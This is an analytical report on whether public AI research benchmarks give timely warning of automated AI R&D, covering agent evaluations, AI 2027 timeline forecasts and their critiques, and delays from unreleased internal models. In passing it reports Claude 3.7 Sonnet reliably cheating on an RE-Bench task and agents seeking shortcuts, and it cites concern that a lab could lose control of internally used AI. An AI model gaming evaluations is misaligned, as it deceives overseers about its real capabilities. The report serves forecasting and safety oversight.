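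The authors were not neutral judges, because they knew an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach. Members of the core team also disclosed that they were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement was imminent. These biases could affect a borderline decision, but they probably don't explain two confident rejections for faults that AI reviewers also found. The small sample is a bigger problem, because results on two questions, both chosen to require originality, are weak evidence of how agents would do on the more routine projects that may make up much of a laboratory's research.

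Kirgis and colleagues could not test Fable 5 as a researcher because Anthropic had deliberately limited the model's abilities on frontier AI R&D. The same limits may have reduced its score on InnovationEval. If so, that score reflects the product outsiders could use more than the model available to Anthropic's staff.

### Improving a method that already works

Much AI research tries to improve a working system, and such improvements are easier to score than a paper. RSI Bench, which the data company Scale AI released on 2 December 2026, has 45 such problems in ten areas, from choosing training data to making finished models run more efficiently. Yi and Gosai (2026) explain in *Introducing RSI Bench* that an agent receives a working baseline, a script for checking its progress and up to 12 H100-hours. An H100-hour is one hour on an H100, a chip that many laboratories use to train AI. The final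 score comes from a hidden test.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that the agent achieves:

**Score = 100 × (agent's result − baseline) / (best possible result − baseline)**

On one task, the baseline solves 11% of the problems and the best possible result is 100%. An agent that reaches 74% has gained 63 of the 89 possible points, so its score is about 71%. An agent that makes the system worse gets a negative score, down to −100, and an invalid submission gets zero. Each model attempts every task three times, and its final score is the average of all attempts.

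GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first of 13 models and closed 29.7% of the gap on average. Claude Fable 5.2 closed 27.4%. Agents made real progress on infrastructure and post-training, but no model averaged more than 6.2% on pre-training tasks. Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text. Yi and Gosai blame the agents' behaviour as well as their technical ability, because the agents stopped early, tested the wrong ideas and looked for shortcuts.

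The 29.7% average is measured on a scale whose top is a theoretical limit, such as zero error, which nobody may be able to reach, so it doesn't mean that AI can do about 30% of AI research. A human expert with the same 12 H100-hours might also close only a small part of the gap. The average is also low partly because Scale AI accepts a task only after its researchers have checked that it is still hard for frontier models.

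The compute budget is also tiny compared with that of serious model development. Tasks planned for the OpenRSI Index, a benchmark still in preview, use between 5,815 and 20,864 H100-hours per run. Its sample pre-training task needs 18,432, about 1,500 times the limit in RSI Bench. Larger tasks might show that agents are better researchers than small tasks suggest, because a good idea sometimes works only at scale. They might also reveal new weaknesses, such as wasting a week of expensive computing on a mistake a person would have noticed on the first day.

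### Everyday work at a research organisation

Epoch AI has also tested agents on its own staff's work, including planning research projects, designing graphics and drafting short articles. This work studies AI rather than building models, so it is only indirect evidence about AI R&D. But the tasks require agents to find the relevant background and decide what matters, and people grade the results by hand against the standard they expect of a colleague.

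The October 2026 round covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempts and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

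Even with an average of 82%, Fable 5.2 might not be able to replace most of an employee's work. If every piece falls short of the standard, someone still has to find and fix the faults in each one. For Epoch AI, that person may need to understand the subject nearly as well as someone who had done the work from the start.

The November results also show how poorly one test can predict another. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and Astra was slightly ahead on RSI Bench. But Astra was 17 points behind Fable on Epoch AI's own work.

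### The argument from missing research judgement

All these studies found similar failures, though their models, tasks and graders differed. ResearchGym's agents were impatient and too confident in weak hypotheses. *InnovatorBench* (Wu et al., 2026) also found impatience and poor resource management in agents built on Claude 4, GPT-5 and two Chinese models. Opus 4.8 abandoned its best ideas within hours. Ten months after ResearchGym appeared, the much stronger agents in RSI Bench still stopped early and tested the wrong ideas.

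The argument for a long capability gap between passing an engineering benchmark and automating research is that these failures all come from poor research judgement. Researchers need this judgement to decide which idea deserves a proper test, how much evidence is enough and when to start again. On this view, agents already do the engineering but lack the judgement. Full automation requires both, and judgement is hard to train without quick grading.

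The claim that agents lack judgement is well supported. ResearchGym's results levelled off well before the deadline, and both Opus runs left more than half the model budget unspent, so a shortage of time or computing power doesn't fully explain the agents' poor results. Early stopping doesn't explain them either, because the loop in the Codex run kept Sol working and the paper was still poor. After their pilot runs, Kirgis and colleagues asked Fable 5 to rewrite the scaffold so that the same failures wouldn't recur, but Fable 5 made sweeping changes based on a single example.

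InnovationEval shows the effects of poor judgement more clearly than the shadow evaluations do. Fable 5.1 abandoned SDPO after a few bad experiments, even though other people had already made the method work. A good researcher would have suspected a mistake in the implementation. It is harder to tell whether Opus was wrong to abandon a hypothesis in the shadow evaluations, because nobody could be sure that the hypothesis was right.

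It is less clear that judgement will be slow to train. The AI reviewers in the shadow evaluations recognised many of the serious faults in the papers, even though the agents could not fix them. If AI reviewers can reliably tell good research from bad, a developer could use their verdicts as a training signal, which Kirgis and colleagues think could bring quick progress. But they also point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. Someone could test this fairly cheaply by giving the same AI reviewers a mixture of strong and weak unpublished papers. If the reviewers reliably told them apart, that would be a strong reason to expect a shorter gap.

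### How long a gap these results support

More than a year after Anthropic's own AI R&D evaluations came close to saturation, the best public models were still far from matching good researchers on whole projects. For full automation, the gap *G* measured from those evaluations is therefore at least a year, unless a laboratory has an unreleased model that is much better at research than anything outsiders have tested.

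These results are much weaker evidence of how many years remain. RSI Bench scores rose from 24.9% for GPT-6 Astra to 29.7% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released within about a month of each other. On Epoch AI's own work, Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more than Fable 5.1 had a few weeks earlier, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored no higher than its predecessor. These comparisons cover only a handful of models, and changes in the tasks or grading may account for part of the difference between Epoch AI's two rounds. Even so, they are hard to reconcile with confident claims that a decade remains. Owen and Bye, who reported some of the worst results for the models, also think progress has been exceptionally fast.

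The small number of projects is another reason for caution. InnovationEval used one paper, the shadow evaluations two and ResearchGym five. RSI Bench has more tasks, but they are much smaller. A few projects can show that agents often fail at open-ended research, but not that they fail at most of the research a laboratory needs, especially when the evaluators looked for questions that demanded originality.

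The most important disagreement is about how much originality the laboratories need. Agents are already good at improving metrics a program can measure, such as training speed. If a laboratory could build much stronger models mainly by making thousands of such improvements, agents might never need to write a good NeurIPS paper. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that these improvements will speed up narrow areas such as efficiency but won't lead to broad self-improvement. In their paper with Kirgis, they concede that nobody knows how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research. If most of it does, the poor results on whole projects support a long gap. Otherwise the gap could close while agents are still failing these tests.

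### Whether harder tests come too late for assisted acceleration

In all the whole-project tests, the agent works mostly alone, so *G* can be negative for assisted acceleration. In a laboratory, researchers could have stepped in when Opus and Fable gave up on their methods too early.

A rule from computing called Amdahl's law shows roughly how much judgement people could keep for themselves. If agents do a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast, and people do the rest at the old speed, the whole project speeds up by this factor:

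**Overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*)**

If engineering and running experiments take up 60% of a project's time and agents make them ten times as fast, the whole project goes about 2.2 times as fast, even if people make every important decision at their old pace. If the share is 40%, even a hundredfold speed-up of that part makes the whole project only 1.7 times as fast. Kapoor and Narayanan cite Amdahl's law as a reason to doubt explosive progress, because the slowest part of the work limits the rest. The law is a weaker reason to doubt a doubling, which only requires agents to take over slightly more than half of the work and do it very quickly. But the work includes waiting for experiments to finish, which agents may not shorten much.

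GPT-5.6 Sol could help researchers but could not replace them. It failed the 2026 repeat of the shadow evaluation, but OpenAI said when it launched the model that researchers were already using it to diagnose failures, run experiments and interpret results (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*, 2026). OpenAI also said that Sol had helped post-train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. These statements are far from proof that OpenAI's research had doubled in speed, because the company was advertising a product and warned that its usage figures did not measure research progress.

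Anthropic is a stronger case. METR's estimate that the pace there had doubled dates from autumn 2026, when the best result on InnovationEval was 15% of the human gain. If METR is right and passing means matching the human paper, InnovationEval already lags the start of assisted acceleration at Anthropic. If a model first passed a year after that doubling and the score came out three months later, the lag would be 15 months.

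The same test could still give useful warning of full automation. An agent that reliably matched good papers without help would be much closer to replacing researchers than any model outsiders had tested by December 2026.

A lower pass mark might make the harder tests useful for both levels, because scores on InnovationEval and RSI Bench can rise gradually long before an agent matches a human. For RSI Bench, the right mark for assisted acceleration could be 25% or less. Choosing it would require scores from several laboratories at the time their research doubled in speed, but RSI Bench came out only in December 2026, after METR had made its estimate for Anthropic.

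## Forecasting the time from a saturated benchmark to automated research

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) is the best-known attempt to quantify the capability gap, *G*. It supports AI 2027, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027, and estimates when the leading AI company would develop a "superhuman coder". Forecasters from the company FutureSearch supplied separate estimates.

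A company has a superhuman coder if, using 5% of its computing budget, it can run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, with each agent doing the coding work of AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The agents need not choose the experiments, so a superhuman coder could exist before full automation, but it would be far beyond AI that only helps researchers work faster. Lifland expected it to make algorithmic progress, which comes from better methods rather than more chips, about 8.5 times as fast, and Jurkovic expected about 5.5 times.

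### A separate estimate for everything RE-Bench omits

The method Lifland trusts more, "benchmarks and gaps", starts from METR's RE-Bench. Lifland and Jurkovic dropped two of the seven tasks, one because models could pass it by luck and the other because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it. Human experts had a median score of 0.66 after eight hours, and the best AI agent in early 2025 scored about 0.6. Lifland and Jurkovic counted the benchmark as saturated at 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human would average. They fitted an S-shaped curve to past record scores, assuming that scores would level off around 2.0, and the curve reached 1.5 in 2026.

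They expected an agent with that score to need substantial supervision on real eight-hour tasks. They therefore listed what else a superhuman coder must be able to do, and estimated how many months of progress each item would take at the 2024 pace. Each milestone includes all the earlier ones, so the times add up. These are the median estimates, with 80% ranges in brackets:

| What the AI still needs | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
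|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks, up to about a month of human work | 18 (2–144) | 16 (1–125) | 12.7 (1.7–48) |
| Larger codebases, up to 500,000 lines | 3 (0.5–18) | 3 (0.5–18) | 11 (2.4–33.9) |
| Working from vague goals without ready-made tests | 6 (0.8–45) | 3 (0.5–18) | 18.3 (1.7–58) |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 1.2 (0.5–3) | 2 (0.7–5.3) |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 0.4 (0.1–2) | 2.4 (0.5–4.7) |
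| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 (1–48) | 6 (1–36) | 13.5 (4.5–36) |
| Anything else | 5.5 (1–30) | 3 (0.5–18) | 14.7 (2–58.8) |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The evidence behind these figures varies widely. For cost, the forecasters had data from Epoch AI, which had found that the price of a given level of performance typically fell about 50-fold a year. At that rate, a 30-fold reduction takes about ten months.

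The forecasters had much less evidence about feedback. Agents working on RE-Bench can check their score whenever they like. In the original study, they checked it 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts checked about three times an hour. Lifland guessed how much agents gained from trying many solutions and keeping the best, what share of the feedback problem this represented, and how much of the problem the earlier milestones would already have solved. Multiplying these guesses gave a range from less than a month to almost four years.

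FutureSearch's forecasters roughly accepted the saturation date for RE-Bench, but they argue in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* that an AI could saturate the benchmark and still be very far from a superhuman coder. Their medians add up to 32 months more than Lifland's, mainly because they allow much more time for AI to learn to work without feedback and to overcome obstacles that nobody has listed.

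A critic quoted in *Comments on AI 2027* doubts the whole approach, because people tend to discover more gaps once AI has crossed the ones they listed. The reply there is that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from superhuman coding, although people did once make this mistake about chess. If the critic is right, Lifland's estimate of less than six months for the "anything else" row is the one most likely to be too low.

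### One path through the model

The fitted curve gave 2026 as the year RE-Bench saturates. If that happens in July, the middle of the year, Lifland's 42.5 months would end in January 2030 at the 2024 pace.

The model shortens this because AI speeds up research along the way. It treats algorithms and computing power as equal halves of AI progress, and AI speeds up only the algorithms:

**Pace of AI progress = (1 + *v*) / 2**

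Here *v* is the speed of algorithmic progress compared with 2024. On Lifland's median figures, *v* rises from about 1.17 when the benchmark saturates to 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. It grows by the same proportion with each step across the gaps, so halfway across it is about 3.2, and overall progress is about 2.1 times as fast as in 2024. At these speeds, 42.5 months of progress at the 2024 pace take about 22 calendar months, ending in April 2028. The forecast then subtracts about a month because companies have new models before the public does. This puts the superhuman coder in March 2028, about 20 months after the public sees RE-Bench saturate.

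Lifland's published median for this method was December 2028, partly because Lifland allowed for saturation as late as 2031.

Doubling the feedback gap, from 6 months to 12, moves the date on this path by only three months, to June 2028. Doubling the gap for longer tasks, from 18 months to 36, moves it by nine months, to December 2028. The speed-ups roughly halve the effect of any change. However, the feedback gap could be far more than twice its median. Raising that guess alone to 45 months, the top of Lifland's own range, moves the date to November 2029 and almost doubles the lead.

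On the same path, progress reaches twice its 2024 pace about 14 months after saturation. So even on these figures, RE-Bench would give noticeably less warning of assisted acceleration than of the superhuman coder.

### Extending the time-horizon trend to a threshold

Lifland and Jurkovic's simpler method skips RE-Bench scores. It chooses a time horizon that would amount to a superhuman coder and asks when the trend will reach it:

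**Months to the threshold = *T* × log₂(*H* / *h*)**

*T* is the doubling time in months, *H* is the threshold, and *h* is the current horizon. In March 2025, *h* was 15 minutes at 80% reliability.

Jurkovic set the threshold at a month and a half of work, or about 240 hours, while Lifland set it at ten working years, or 20,000 hours, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. Lifland thought that an AI able to do six-month projects in a real company could probably automate large coding projects, but raised the figure because METR's tasks were tidy and its human completion times were slow.

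The doubling time was also uncertain. METR's long-run figure of seven months had shortened to about three and a half from 2024 onwards, and the forecasters chose a median of 4.5. From March 2025, a steady trend gives these dates:

| Threshold | Doublings needed | 7 months each | 4.5 months each | 3.5 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 hours | 9.9 | December 2030 | December 2028 | February 2028 |
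| 20,000 hours | 16.3 | September 2034 | April 2031 | December 2029 |

These dates leave out the speed-up from AI research and the roughly four months the forecast added for making the system faster and cheaper. Doubling the threshold delays the date by only one doubling time, so a moderate error in the threshold changes the date little. But Lifland's threshold is 83 times Jurkovic's, which adds 22 to 45 months.

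Better measurements of today's models won't establish the threshold, because the tasks they are tested on differ in kind from research. Second Thoughts points to METR's 16-point scale for task messiness. The longer tasks in the 2025 study averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. An AI might therefore have a time horizon of years on tidy tasks and still be unable to write a good research paper.

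The forecast also depends on the shape of the growth curve. Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, that growth would be faster than exponential, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings fit within 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months. The horizon would then become infinite in December 2028, so any threshold would be reached by that date. Jurkovic's would be reached in August 2027 and Lifland's in April 2028, a gap of eight months, compared with 29 months on the steady trend.

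### titotal's critique and the reply

In June 2025, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, reported that the forecast's simulation did not use the fitted RE-Bench curve. It used saturation dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves, with ranges of September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland and August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic. The curve was a poor guide anyway. With a ceiling of 1.4, scores would never have reached 1.5, and when titotal let the data determine the ceiling, the fit implied that scores had already nearly stopped rising.

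titotal also objected that the gaps were guesses about a technology that doesn't exist yet, so nobody could check them. At least one clashed with the rest of the model. Lifland's estimate for larger codebases assumed a doubling time of three months, but by that point the model's own accelerating curve would have cut it to 1.2.

The objection to the accelerating curve was that it reaches infinity on the same date whatever the starting horizon. On this curve, even a model that starts with a horizon of one nanosecond would become a superhuman coder before the end of 2029. titotal then fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points almost equally well. One gave an infinite horizon by 2030, and the other gave a horizon of a few months. A further comparison of six curves, each with a plausible rationale, produced forecasts ranging from less than a year away to never.

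The forecasters paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and replied at length that December in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. They basically agreed that the RE-Bench step had no point and blamed a lack of time. They also admitted a bug in how the model sped up research, which had made the time-horizon method's median nine months earlier. Fixing it lengthens the 22 months on the path worked out above to about 26. With every correction from titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, the method's median moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

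They kept the accelerating curve and said they should have given it more weight. Their main argument is that a task's length is the time people need for it, so an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling can never reach. They add that a two-year project and a one-year project need much the same skills in planning and correcting mistakes, so later doublings should be easier. On the nanosecond, they reply that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the starting doubling time, because the difficulty of the next doubling depends on how capable the AI already is.

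The answer about the nanosecond is convincing, but it doesn't justify the figure of 10%. When Lifland estimated the difficulty of successive doublings without looking at the implications, the curve turned out to be too aggressive at short horizons. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, thought that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. That is a fair defence of the curve, but not of the RE-Bench step, where the forecasters had little evidence linking a score to a date for automation and relied mostly on their own judgement.

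### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, replaced both methods with a single AI Futures Model around the end of 2025. The new model has no RE-Bench step and allows for diminishing returns to research, and users can add one overall gap in place of the list of gaps. Its first milestone is an "automated coder", which exists when the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

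The first version still used METR's time horizons to decide how capable an automated coder had to be. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method had "huge weaknesses". They didn't know which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They added two other ways to set the required capability, company revenue and coding uplift, and gave uplift the most weight.

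A simple version of the uplift method assumes that the gain from AI, which is uplift minus one, doubles at a steady rate:

**Months to an automated coder = *T* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1))**

Here *u* is the current uplift and *U* is the uplift at which the milestone arrives. Kokotajlo's estimates in the August update were *u* = 2, *U* = 20 and *T* = 5 months, which give 21 months, or May 2028. Raising *U* to 32, the median in the full model, adds less than four months, so the forecast depends much less on the threshold than it did with time horizons.

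The date depends heavily on present uplift, though. A survey of Anthropic's employees in April 2026 put uplift at 4, which would bring the automated coder forward to September 2027. At 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, the date is 2030. People can measure uplift now, unlike the horizon of a future automated coder. But the measurements that matter have to come from inside the companies, so forecasters who had started from a public benchmark were now relying mainly on private information.

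### Ahead of the forecast or behind it

For most of 2026, events seemed to be moving more slowly than in the AI 2027 scenario. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable quantities were progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the estimate to about 75% in July. The project's August estimate was 70% to 90%, with uplift among the measures furthest behind.

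Forecasts of 2025 benchmark scores erred in both directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88%, while the actual score was 81%, and that forecasters underestimated progress on Cybench. Forecasting next year's score is easier than forecasting the time from a saturated benchmark to automated research, because forecasters can check their errors within months.

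The outlook reversed in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up, which put events five months ahead of AI 2027. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by then. The forecasters all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. At that point, a company would rather keep its AI researchers than the world's best human team working without AI, which is close to what Cotra calls parity.

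Their methods still gave different dates. When they kept only the simulations that matched a 1.7-fold acceleration, the median date was February 2027. A straight extrapolation of recent progress in research judgement gave July or September 2027, and an extrapolation of employees' reported uplift gave mid-2028. Some of these dates are earlier than Kokotajlo's August date for the automated coder, even though they are for a much harder milestone. One estimate from inside one company had changed the forecast more than a year of public benchmark scores had.

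In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worried that some people were overreacting, and thought they should have revised their views months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying much the same about their own pace. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, was surprised, as the AI Futures Project had been. He had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Naam, however, argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that events are far behind the forecasts, because agents inside OpenAI and Google reliably complete only much shorter tasks than the charts imply.

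Both sides could be right about what they measured. Naam's comparison concerns the length of task an agent can do reliably by itself, while METR's estimate concerns how fast a company moves when people and agents work together. Agents may speed up human researchers at much shorter horizons than forecasters had assumed. An early-2026 post, *METR Time Horizons*, guessed that a horizon of about six months would be enough to double the pace of research and that models might reach it by early 2028. If METR's estimate for Anthropic is right, the company's pace doubled more than a year before that, when the best public models had horizons of about a week. Anthropic may have had stronger models in private, but a one-week horizon would have to double more than four times to reach six months.

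The 2025 gap model did rather better on this point. On the path above, the speed of progress doubles about 14 months after saturation, or about 21 months with the bug corrected. Anthropic's own AI R&D tests were close to saturation in November 2025, and METR's estimate came about a year later. But those tests were not RE-Bench, and a single case at one company could easily match the forecast by luck.

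Forecasts of full automation can't be checked against an outcome yet, though one of the larger gaps may be closing. TasteVal, a benchmark from P-Zero Research, tests how well AI designs experiments and interprets their results on eight tasks from real AI development. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 beat a baseline set by 24 human experts, at about a thirtieth of their cost per attempt, and that this ability had doubled roughly every three months since December 2025. Partly for this reason, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark moved his forecast for full recursive self-improvement from 2028 to 2027. These results are much better than those of agents working alone on whole projects, but TasteVal gives the AI its problem and doesn't test whether it can decide which problem is worth working on.

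## Unreleased models, private tools and larger computing budgets

The AI 2027 forecast subtracted only about a month to account for a company having a new model before the public does. The argument for a lag is that this period can last much longer, and that the company can get far more out of the model during it than an outside tester could. In the formula, secrecy lengthens the disclosure delay, *D*, while private tools and extra computing power shorten the capability gap, *G*.

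Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, made an early and detailed version of this argument in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025). Companies use their most advanced systems internally first, where outsiders see little and few rules apply. A company could use such a system for AI research, build a better one with the results, and repeat the process without releasing anything. Stix and colleagues worried mainly that a company might lose control of its AI or quietly gain enormous power. The same process would also make public benchmarks useless as a warning, because outsiders would be testing products several generations behind the company's internal systems.

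In 2025 this was mostly a thought experiment. By the end of 2026 there were real models with dates attached.

### From first use to a published score

In outline, training ends, staff begin using the model, the company reviews its safety, some or all customers get access, outsiders test it, and somebody publishes the scores. These stages often overlap. *D* excludes the time between the end of training and first use.

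Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented case. According to Anthropic's *System Card* for the model (2026), early signs in training suggested that it would be very capable. For the first time, the company held a 24-hour alignment review before widespread internal use, to check that the model would not damage internal systems. Staff got an early version on 24 February 2026. Anthropic published the scores on 7 April, a disclosure delay of 42 days, and gave access only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

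That figure may be slightly too high, because staff started with an early version and the published scores come from the final one. If only the final version could pass a given test, the delay for that test was shorter than 42 days.

A safety review before staff can use the model delays both the onset and the public score, so it doesn't change the lead, whereas a review between internal use and release delays only the score. Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities. If OpenAI's researchers kept using Astra during that delay, the slower release also lengthened *D*.

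Outside testing need not add delay, because some of it happens before release. METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview during a limited period in March and estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR had also evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release in November 2025, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025).

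Most testers don't get such access. When Todd wrote *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Epoch AI had not released an official Epoch Capabilities Index score for Mythos Preview, and outside estimates put the model on the existing trend. Anthropic had published a score on its own version of the index, which also uses internal benchmarks. On that basis, *Over eight months of progress in two* argued that Anthropic had made at least half a year's normal progress in two months. The public could not safely compare Anthropic's score with the scores of other companies' models.

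### Six dated cases

The Indian Express gives METR's dates for three Anthropic models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, that were unreleased when METR published its assessment of the company on 5 November. News reports give the public dates for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model existed by 10 August, when Axios published *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI said it would release Astra broadly soon but would at first limit its most powerful cyber abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

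| Model | First use by staff | What outsiders received | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 (early version) | Scores on 7 April 2026; access for selected partners only | 42 days to the scores |
| Claude Fable 5 | Unknown | Scores and general release in June 2026 | Unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unknown; model existed by 10 August 2026 | Broad release some time after 1 September 2026 | Unknown; more than 22 days from the first reports to release |
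| Model 2 | By 14 August 2026; training ended in July | No release by 5 November 2026 | At least 83 days in use without a release |
| Model 3 | Unknown; training ended in August or September 2026 | No release by 5 November 2026 | Unknown; 36 to 96 days since training ended |
| Model 4 | Unknown; training ended in September or October 2026 | No release by 5 November 2026 | Unknown; 5 to 65 days since training ended |

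Only Mythos Preview has both dates needed to calculate *D*. One case is a poor basis for estimating a typical delay, and this one may be unusual because Anthropic published scores for a model it had decided not to sell generally. According to the model's system card, no previous model had been handled that way. If Anthropic had waited for a general release, the public would have seen nothing comparable until Fable 5 in June. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two configurations of a single model, according to their system card (Anthropic, 2026), and Mythos 5 is broadly similar in strength to Mythos Preview. Someone who could test only generally available models would therefore have waited more than three months after Anthropic's staff first had a model of this class.

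We can't tell from the codenames whether Models 3 and 4 later went on sale under other names. If either did, the delay before its release could have been ordinary.

Even a short delay can hide noticeable progress. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by about 30% in 42 days and about 70% in 83 days. That much growth could take a model past a narrow pass mark, but it wouldn't turn a model that fails at open-ended research into one that can run a laboratory.

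### Models that a company never plans to release

Anthropic said in August that it had no plans to release Model 2, but it was using the model heavily inside the company for coding, agentic work and generating data, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release.

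An unreleased model is not by itself evidence of a large secret advance in capability. METR's list includes an unreleased Anthropic model from 2022. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 was only somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, a smaller improvement than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

The difference between internal and public models seems to have grown by November. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. People in both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal, and whether to train new ones at all. The sources are anonymous, and "far more powerful" is not a measurement. But an Anthropic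 mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so at least one very strong model was in use before the public could test it.

A middle course would be to sell limited access through products for business, science or mathematics, an option Business Today describes in *'Stop training new models'*. This might not help a benchmark tester much, because an agent needs to run code, read files and launch experiments to take a research benchmark, and a narrow product may not allow that. Neither company had announced a decision to keep its next generation of models internal when Exame published *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* on 24 November 2026. OpenAI had postponed GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety criteria, but released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

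If a company never publishes a model's score, *D* for that model has no end. The lag then has no upper limit either, because the limit on it was the disclosure delay. In practice the public signal would come from some other model, either a later release from the same company or a rival's. With several laboratories, the formula needs the earliest of their publication dates:

**Date of the public signal = the earliest (*tᵢ* + *Dᵢ*) among all laboratories**

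Here *tᵢ* is the date on which laboratory *i* first uses a model that can pass the test, and *Dᵢ* is its disclosure delay. Suppose the leader starts using such a model in January and keeps it secret permanently. A rival starts using one in June and publishes six weeks later. The public sees a passing score in the middle of July, so the effective delay is about six and a half months. Permanent secrecy at one laboratory therefore adds only a limited delay if its rivals are close behind and still publish. If all the leading laboratories keep their best models internal, public scores stop rising at the level of the best models they are willing to release, even while their internal research speeds up.

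A company can share scores for a model it has not released. Anthropic gave METR such scores, and METR estimated that the company's progress had become 1.9 times as fast, compared with 1.7 times in Anthropic's own system card for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Mowshowitz notes that with public models alone, one could still have argued that Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying pace had not changed. The scores for unreleased models made that argument much harder to defend.

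METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July were already past the company's own early warning threshold. The review did not come out until 5 November, 113 days later.

### Why the same model does more inside the laboratory

A laboratory can give its own model a better working environment than an outside tester can. A private scaffold might let agents start training runs on the company's cluster, search the records of earlier experiments and share results with one another. An agent with access to the company's code can modify the real training system, while an agent in a public test gets a small copy prepared by someone outside the company. Records of failed experiments are especially valuable, because few people publish them and an agent that can read them need not repeat the experiments.

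The model a company uses internally may also differ from the one it releases. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview mentions a "helpful only" version without safeguards, which the company used for some of its risk evaluations. The limits on Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research are a more direct problem for benchmarks, because even a general release with published scores may not end the disclosure delay for the abilities that matter if they are limited in this way.

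The laboratory can also run many agents at once. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

**P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ**

In ResearchGym, GPT-5 beat the older methods in 1 of 15 runs. If every run had that chance of success, ten runs would give an even chance of at least one success, and 45 would give about 96%. A model that looks very unreliable in a public test could therefore be useful to a company that can pay for many runs and discard the failures.

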